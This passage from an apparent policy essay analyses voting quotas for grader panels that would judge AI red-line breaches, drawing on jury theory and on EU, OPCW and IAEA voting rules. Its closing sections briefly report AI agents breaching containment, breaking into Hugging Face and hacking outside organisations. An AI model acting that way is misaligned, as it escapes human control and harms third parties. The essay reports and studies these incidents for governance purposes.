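| Votes for breach | Probability if errors are independent | Probability after the rough discount |
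|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 13% |
| 6 | 99% | 27% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 83% |

With the discounted figures, a body that considers missed breaches nine times as bad as false findings needs five votes instead of four, and one that considers the two errors equally bad needs eight instead of five. For a body that considers false findings nine times as bad as missed breaches, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

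This adjustment is rough. Kohli's judges were all LLMs, and human weapons experts may share fewer mistakes or more. Scaling also treats every item alike, although shared errors probably cluster on certain kinds of answer. But the adjustment is in the right direction. When votes carry little information, each one changes the probability less, so the decision depends more on the prior and on how serious each kind of error is. If the transcript had come from a well-documented complaint with a prior of 30%, eight votes would give a discounted probability of 94%, enough to satisfy even the body most worried about false findings.

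### The general rule

Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan derived the best rule for panels of any fixed size in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). The rule extends Nitzan and Paroush's weighted vote to graders who are better at recognising breaches than non-breaches, or the reverse. A grader's weight depends only on those two abilities, while the prior and how bad each kind of error is affect only the total weight needed for a finding. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (2007) that the weight is usually found by dividing the likelihood ratio of a vote for breach by that of a vote against, then taking the logarithm. Each of the nine graders has a weight of log 36.

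When all graders are equally good, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a quota. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, give the condition for the best one. For *n* graders with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a prior *p*, the quota is the smallest whole number above

[*n* ln(*c*/(1 − *s*)) + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) + ln(C_false/C_missed)] / [ln(*s*/(1 − *c*)) + ln(*c*/(1 − *s*))].

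For the nine graders, this comes to 4.6 votes if false findings and missed breaches are equally bad, 5.2 if false findings are nine times as bad, and 3.99 if missed breaches are nine times as bad. Rounding up gives the quotas of five, six and four.

Only the first term in the formula grows with the size of the panel. Making one error nine times as bad as the other moves the cut-off by 0.6 of a vote whether there are 9 graders or 900. With 900, the best quotas would be 378, 379 and 380, so the question of how bad each error is would hardly matter. Laslier and Weibull prove that in very large panels the best share of votes depends only on the graders' sensitivity and specificity, and for these graders it is about 42%. But a body can't avoid that question by hiring more graders, because the proof requires graders' errors to be independent, and shared mistakes limit how much even a very large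 panel helps.

The formula can also justify the special majorities that many constitutions and company charters require. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best quota from the size of the body, its members' ability, and an initial bias in favour of the status quo. A presumption that the developer complied with the rule would be such a bias. But if the prior of 5% already reflects how seldom models cross the line, adding this presumption for the same reason would count that reason twice and make the quota too high.

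### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring a unanimous vote protects a developer from false findings if the nine graders vote honestly and independently, since all nine will wrongly call a harmless answer a breach only once in a billion times. But the panel will also miss 433 of the 500 breaches, because one mistaken grader is enough to block a finding.

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule may not protect the innocent. Jurors in their model all want the right verdict, but each thinks about when her own vote will matter. Under unanimity, it matters only if everyone else votes to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does.

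A grader who thinks the weapons transcript is harmless can change the result only if the other eight have all voted for breach. If they voted honestly, their votes multiply the odds of a breach by nearly 17 million, while her own doubts divide the odds by only 4.5. She is almost certainly wrong when her vote matters, so she should vote for breach against her own judgment.

The other eight can reason in the same way, which makes their votes weaker evidence of a breach than she assumed. In equilibrium, graders who see no breach vote for one just often enough that eight votes for a breach leave a grader who sees none indifferent. With the example's numbers and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, they do so 46% of the time. Under unanimity, the panel would then make about 23 false findings and miss about 322 breaches in 10,000 items. Requiring only five votes would reduce those figures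 to 8.5 and 9.8.

Adding graders would not help. According to *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under a unanimity rule never falls to zero, however large the jury. In the example, the share of harmless items wrongly judged harmful rises with the size of the panel, from 0.24% with nine graders towards 0.33%.

The same reasoning does no damage under the right quota. When a finding takes five votes, a grader's vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. Her honest vote then makes the count either 5 to 4 for breach, in which case the probability of a breach is 81%, or 5 to 4 against, in which case it is 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the honest vote is the better one in both cases. Laslier and Weibull show more generally that if graders have the same skill, the same prior and the same view of how bad each error is, a quota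 is the best one exactly when no grader can improve the result by voting dishonestly while the others vote honestly.

Strategic votes can even help when graders differ in skill. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a panel of three in which one member is always right and the other two are right two thirds of the time. An honest majority vote is right 8 times out of 9. But if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, they cancel out and the expert decides every case correctly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the best quota is the same whether members vote strategically, honestly or in some mixture, as long as they all want the right answer and agree on how bad each kind of error is. An enforcing body can therefore choose a quota without knowing whether its graders will vote strategically.

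### Do people vote this way?

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each person in a group of three or six privately saw one ball drawn from a jar, and the group then voted on which of two jars was in use. Some groups needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for conviction, and others needed a majority. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even though their ball pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

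However, the groups convicted wrongfully less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. This is probably because people don't calculate perfectly, and under unanimity a single vote to acquit stops a conviction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a strict quota changes how people vote, but gives less reason to fear that it would increase false findings.

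Graders may also care about more than the verdict. Laslier and Weibull show that under majority rule, even a slight dislike of voting against one's own opinion makes honest voting rational if the panel is large enough. Publishing each grader's vote has the same effect if the truth later comes out and graders care about their reputations. LLM judges pose less of a problem because the body can leave the quota out of their instructions.

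### When graders talk first

Real juries discuss a case before they vote, which the 1998 model left out. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) added either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Each change made honest voting rational under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produced fewer errors than any other rule.

A mistrial helps because a lone dissent no longer acquits the defendant. Suppose all nine graders must agree either to find a breach or to clear the developer, and any split sends the item to a fresh panel. A grader's vote then matters if the other eight all favour breach or all oppose it. She can't infer a breach just from the fact that her vote matters, so she has less reason to ignore her own judgment. The difficulty for an enforcing body is the number of retrials, because nine graders who vote honestly will be unanimous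 on only about 13% of breaches and 39% of harmless items.

A straw poll before the vote lets graders pool what they think, so that everyone can see how strong the evidence is. But people reveal their opinions honestly only if they want similar things. Suppose the quota is five and one grader believes a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false finding, so she wants a finding whenever four of the nine graders see a breach. If she sees none, she may say that she does, in case exactly four others see one and her report brings the count to five. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) reports that people in the jar experiment tended to reveal their information in the straw poll, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicted.

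Gerardi and Yariv went further and allowed any form of discussion. They proved that the same set of outcomes is then possible under every quota short of unanimity, even if the jurors want different things. Suppose the graders agree on an answer in discussion and all nine vote for it. Under a quota of five, six or seven, no single grader can change the result by switching their vote, so nobody has a reason to. Whether graders tell the truth in discussion depends on how the group will use what they say, and the quota doesn't change that either. Unanimity makes fewer outcomes possible because one grader can block a finding.

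The quota can still matter. The theorem establishes which outcomes are possible, not which of them a panel will reach, and a group that knows it needs seven votes may well discuss a case differently from one that needs five. The argument also depends on graders voting with the group when they know their votes can't change the outcome, and some will vote their conscience instead. The theorem doesn't apply if the body counts private votes taken before the discussion.

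Researchers disagree about which quota produces the best discussion. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members agree. In their model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, however, shows that unanimity can support a fully honest debate only if everyone knows that all members always want the same thing. Graders nominated by rival governments won't meet that condition. Giving them more time to gather evidence seems worthwhile, but requiring all nine to agree would let any of those governments protect its own companies.

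A unanimous vote can also be a warning. Under the traditional rules of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that this rule makes sense if someone may have corrupted the court. If there is a 1% chance that someone has bribed or threatened all nine graders into voting for breach, a 9 to 0 vote implies only a 43% chance of a breach, because a corrupted panel is a much likelier explanation than nine independent false alarms. An 8 to 1 vote makes a breach practically certain, since a corrupted panel would have had no dissenter. A body shouldn't adopt the Sanhedrin's rule, because anyone who controls nine votes could have one grader dissent. But it has reason to check a unanimous panel for interference or a shared mistake before relying on its vote.

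### Which error is worse?

The case for a low quota is that some harm can't be undone. If a model gives substantial help towards a mass-casualty weapon and the graders miss the breach, the model stays available to everyone who wants that help. A company whose product is withdrawn by mistake can get it back, with compensation if necessary. If a thousand deaths are at stake on one side and a few months' revenue on the other, a ratio of nine to one between the two harms is far too small.

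That comparison leaves out how likely the harm is. C_missed is the expected damage from leaving this model in use, which depends on whether anyone would misuse it, whether they would succeed, and whether the finding would stop them. If anyone can get the same help from a model with downloadable weights, withdrawing this one prevents much less damage. But if the possible disaster is large enough, even a small chance of it can outweigh the developer's losses.

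On the other hand, a false finding may harm others besides the developer. States comply with an agreement partly because they expect it to treat them fairly. If a country's leading company is wrongly accused of a catastrophic breach, its government might withdraw from the agreement, stop sharing logs or ignore later correct findings. The false finding would then cause other breaches to be missed.

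Suppose the body screens 10,000 ordinary transcripts, and only 10 contain breaches. A quota of four votes would catch practically all 10 but also produce about 83 false findings, so nearly nine in ten accusations would be wrong. An agreement is unlikely to survive that many false accusations. Someone can consistently favor a low quota for a well-supported case and oppose it for random audits, because the prior probability of a breach is much lower in an audit.

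Much of the disagreement depends on two empirical questions: how much harm a finding would prevent, and how governments would react to a mistaken one. There is little evidence on either, since no body has yet enforced an international red line on AI. The same quota also can't be right for findings that lead to a public condemnation, a fine and a temporary restriction, because these do very different amounts of damage if they are wrong.

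### A low quota to investigate and a high one to condemn

Legal systems usually have several stages between a complaint and a verdict. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analyses how the decision rule for one stage should account for the stages after it. Kaplow points out that prosecutors and government agencies investigate and screen cases before beginning formal proceedings, but that neither judges nor scholars had worked out coherent standards for when a case should go forward.

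A simple version of the calculation shows why the first bar should be low. Suppose an investigation would reveal the truth but impose a burden *K*. If the body would otherwise find no breach, investigating is worthwhile when *P* × C_missed is greater than *K*. If it would otherwise find a breach, investigating is worthwhile when (1 − *P*) × C_false is greater than *K*. If each error is 100 times as bad as that burden, the body should investigate whenever the probability of a breach is between 1% and 99%.

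If the graders' errors are independent, the vote falls in that range when four or five of the nine graders see a breach. After the rough discount for shared mistakes, any count from two to nine falls in it. The panel's vote would then be useful for deciding what to investigate, but never enough for a finding by itself.

The gain can be large if the investigation produces new evidence. Suppose items with at least four of nine votes go to a second panel, whose members see complete logs and laboratory tests and so have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Of the 10,000 items with 500 breaches, about 578 go forward, including 498 breaches, so the first stage raises the prior from 5% to 86%. If the second panel requires six votes, the two stages together miss about 2 breaches and make practically no false findings, whereas a single panel with a quota of six would miss 43 breaches.

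Most of this improvement disappears if the second panel makes the same mistakes as the first. The second panel also must not count the first panel's votes twice, once in the 86% prior and again as a reason to defer to worried colleagues.

The body can set a separate threshold for temporary measures. If leaving a feature on when the model is dangerous could do nine times as much harm as restricting it for a month when the model is harmless, a 10% probability that the model is dangerous is enough to restrict the feature. The body might reasonably require 90% before it publicly condemns the developer. With nine independent graders, these thresholds would mean four votes to restrict the feature and six to condemn the developer.

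Staging has drawbacks too. News of an investigation can damage a company almost as much as a finding, especially if people don't understand how little it takes to open one. Graders who know that their vote only opens an investigation may vote for breach more casually, which lowers their specificity and sends more harmless cases to the second stage. Each stage at which the body can drop a case also adds a chance of missing a breach.

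The original dispute also returns if the investigation is inconclusive. Suppose that after the laboratory tests and the second vote, the probability of a breach is 40%. Someone who thinks a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false finding would consider it a serious mistake to lift the restriction, while someone who thinks the reverse would consider it a serious mistake to condemn the developer. More evidence might settle the matter, but if none is available, someone has to choose which error to risk. Governments should make that choice before the first case, while they don't yet know whose model the panel will judge.

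## How existing bodies vote on breaches and alerts

Governments have set voting thresholds for accusing one another of breaking weapons treaties, and the EU has set them for a panel of AI experts. Governments have never set one for finding that an AI system crossed an international red line.

### The EU's expert panel

The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission, and don't represent governments. They can't work for an AI developer in a way that could affect their independence.

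The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's quotas. If a member working on one of the panel's tasks wants the Commission to demand documents from a developer, at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must authorise the request. A "qualified alert" to the AI Office needs a simple majority, or at least 31 members. The Commission says it requires a majority because of what an alert could mean for the developer.

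An alert is still far from a finding of breach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), to issue an alert the panel only has to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office then decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model, ask the developer for changes, or close the alert. The developer might never hear about an alert, even if all 60 experts voted for it. The Office can also refuse the panel's request for documents.

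The majority may be harder to reach than it looks, because it is a majority of all members, not of the votes cast. If only 45 members voted, an alert would need 69% of them. However, the Commission told the panel to write voting rules that include a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the panel could issue alerts that way, a member who missed the email would in effect vote yes instead of no.

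Confidentiality is a bigger problem for accuracy. Only the member who requested a developer's documents and the colleagues on the same task, usually two, may see them. If an alert depended on those documents, the other 57 members would have to vote based on three people's account of them. Even a unanimous vote could then be little more informative than three votes, because any mistake the three made would affect every vote.

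The panel has already helped with one investigation by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026). The AI Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment. The Commission did not report any qualified alert.

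### Inspections that states must vote to stop

At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the voters are states rather than experts. Its Executive Council has 41 member states and generally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes if every state votes, according to the OPCW. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 states, vote to stop it.

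This shifts the burden of gathering votes from the state requesting a challenge inspection to the states that want to stop it. If the inspection were an ordinary matter of substance, the requesting state would need 28 supporters, and 14 states could block it by voting no or abstaining. Under the actual rule, opponents need 31 votes to stop the inspection, and it goes ahead if 11 states vote against stopping it or abstain.

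The rule makes sense if a blocked inspection is much worse than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary inspection wastes time and may expose trade secrets, while a blocked one leaves the suspicion unresolved and gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. A body that enforces AI red lines would face a similar choice about inspecting a developer's logs, which are far easier to destroy than a chemical plant. It would also need a way to stop rivals from requesting inspections just to learn how a competitor trains its models.

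The council's seats are divided by region, with ten for a group of Western states, nine each for Africa and Asia, and fewer for the others. No two regions together have 28 votes, but the Western group needs only one more state to prevent the council from blocking an inspection. The OPCW notes that the council has generally worked by consensus, so the quotas may matter mostly as a guide to what each side could expect if negotiations failed.

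The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, proposes a treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The treaty's council would have 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with one vote each. A challenge inspection would need a majority, or 8 votes if all the states took part. Surprisingly for a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, this makes an inspection harder to start than it is under the chemical weapons rules.

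The draft is much stricter about permission to train large models. It bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and two thirds of the council must approve any exemption, such as one for medical technology. If all 15 states voted, six could block an exemption. The Director-General, who runs the agency's staff, could change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. MIRI presents the text as an illustration and calls its numerical thresholds guesses, so the draft is better evidence of what its writers fear than of which quotas work.

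### What inspectors report and what governments vote on

The recent dispute over Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how a technical assessment can lead to a political decision. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites in Iran. The agency's 35-state board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with the investigation into those traces, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The board voted for the referral on 9 September 2026. It had already found Iran in "non-compliance" in June 2025, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes.

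*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that 23 states voted for the referral, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against and eight abstained. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had submitted the resolution.

The governments voted on whether Iran was still breaking its obligations and whether to involve the Security Council. They did not vote on whether a sample contained uranium, which a laboratory can test, so a government could accept every measurement and still vote no. In June 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the board passed another resolution on Iran. Russia's ambassador objected on the grounds of blame rather than uranium. According to Shafirko, in *Россия, КНР и Нигер выступили против резолюции МАГАТЭ по Ирану*, the ambassador said the United States was shifting responsibility from the aggressor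 to the victim.

Inspectors also could not establish what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because they had not had access to key facilities since the strikes began in June 2025. An AI body could be in the same position if a developer refused to hand over its logs. It might have strong evidence that the developer failed to cooperate but little evidence that the developer's model crossed a red line. It would need to keep those two accusations separate.

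The June vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and the same three states voted against. This could be bloc voting, in which governments side with their allies whatever the evidence, or governments may have honestly judged similar evidence the same way twice. Two votes are too few to tell. But China and Russia are allies of Iran, and the four sponsors are allies of one another, so it would be a mistake to treat the 34 recorded positions as independent assessments. A vote on an American or Chinese AI company would probably divide governments along similar lines.

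How a body counts abstentions can also decide a case. Under the IAEA's statute, the board takes most decisions by a majority of members present and voting, so the referral passed with 23 of the 26 votes cast. If it had needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, it would have failed by one.

### Whether quotas rise with the consequences

The table shows the main quotas, assuming that every member votes where the rule is a share of the votes.

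| Body | Who votes | Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Request a developer's documents | 20 |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Issue a qualified alert | 31 |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 states | Decide a matter of substance | 28 |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 states | Stop a challenge inspection | 31 |
| IAEA board | 35 states | Refer a state to the Security Council | More for than against |
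| Council in MIRI's draft | 15 states | Approve a challenge inspection | 8 |
| Council in MIRI's draft | 15 states | Exempt an activity from the training limits | 10 |

The EU requires more votes for decisions with more serious consequences, which fits the argument for making it easier to investigate than to condemn. The chemical weapons rules go further by letting an inspection start without any votes in favour. But the OPCW's highest quota is for stopping an inspection, and the highest in MIRI's draft is for allowing an exemption. These quotas protect the public from missed dangers, whereas a high quota for finding a breach would protect the accused.

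The IAEA's board uses the same quota, a simple majority, to find a state non-compliant and to refer it to the Security Council. Sanctions are harder to pass because they need nine of the Council's 15 votes and any permanent member can veto them. Gauquelin and Zappei describe the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can block any sanctions. An AI body that referred cases to the Security Council would have the same difficulty with companies from the United States and China, since both countries have a veto.

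In all of these bodies, independent experts can advise but can't make a binding finding of breach. The EU's experts can raise an alarm, but the AI Office decides how to respond. The IAEA's inspectors can report what they found, but governments decide whether to call it non-compliance. This limit may be necessary to get governments to join, but it means that the people with the most relevant knowledge don't make the final decision.

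Copying any of these quotas on the assumption that they produce accurate findings would be a mistake, because negotiators chose them without measuring how often voters miss real breaches or accuse innocent states. Suspicions that never reached a vote leave no record of a missed breach, and a body that usually works by consensus has few close votes to study. Even with a full record, measuring these errors would require an independent way to find out which accusations were true. A rule may also last for decades because it seldom produces a finding against anyone powerful, rather than because it is accurate.

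### What happens to dissent

Other international bodies assess AI without setting a quota. The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned, has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Under the procedures for its first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair was to seek consensus and, if the panel couldn't agree, decide what the report would say. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

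Letting a chair overrule everyone prevents deadlock, but it suits a report better than a breach finding. A developer is unlikely to accept a finding that depended on one person. The right to a footnote is still worth copying because it lets dissenters explain their objections without blocking the result.

The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its scientific panel on AI, each serving in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Yet the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content as a broad consensus, adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and does not list which members rejected which points.

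Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the panel for smoothing over its disagreements in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026). They asked it to define how much agreement counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each. They misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean all 40 members objected to something. Their main criticism still seems right, because a government reading about a risk can't tell whether 39 of the experts agreed or 25, or whether the others thought the risk was smaller or larger.

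The IAEA vote was more transparent in one way, because diplomats told reporters the count and which states had voted no. But a named state's vote may reflect its alliances more than the evidence. The EU regulation requires the panel to publish its members' names and interests, as well as most of its opinions, but it doesn't specifically require vote counts or dissents. If an AI body worried about pressure on its experts, it could publish their reasons without their names, but readers would then find conflicts of interest harder to spot.

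Agreement between these bodies is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Each body has dozens of other experts, so he doesn't control their conclusions. But if all three reached the same view of an incident, their agreement would not count as three independent confirmations.

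### Assessing an incident without finding a breach

In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

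The panel assessed what the incident implied about the risk of loss of control, which it defined as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It called these conclusions findings, but it did not find that OpenAI had breached an international rule. Its mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do, which probably makes it easier for scientists to discuss an incident frankly. The UN does not have to approve their conclusions.

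No international body has the power to find that an AI system crossed a global red line. The institution that 22 leaders called for in September is still a proposal. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The European Commission comes closest, although it enforces EU law rather than an international agreement. Its powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during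 testing, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes. Investigators could therefore disagree about whether the Act applies even if they agree on what the agents did.
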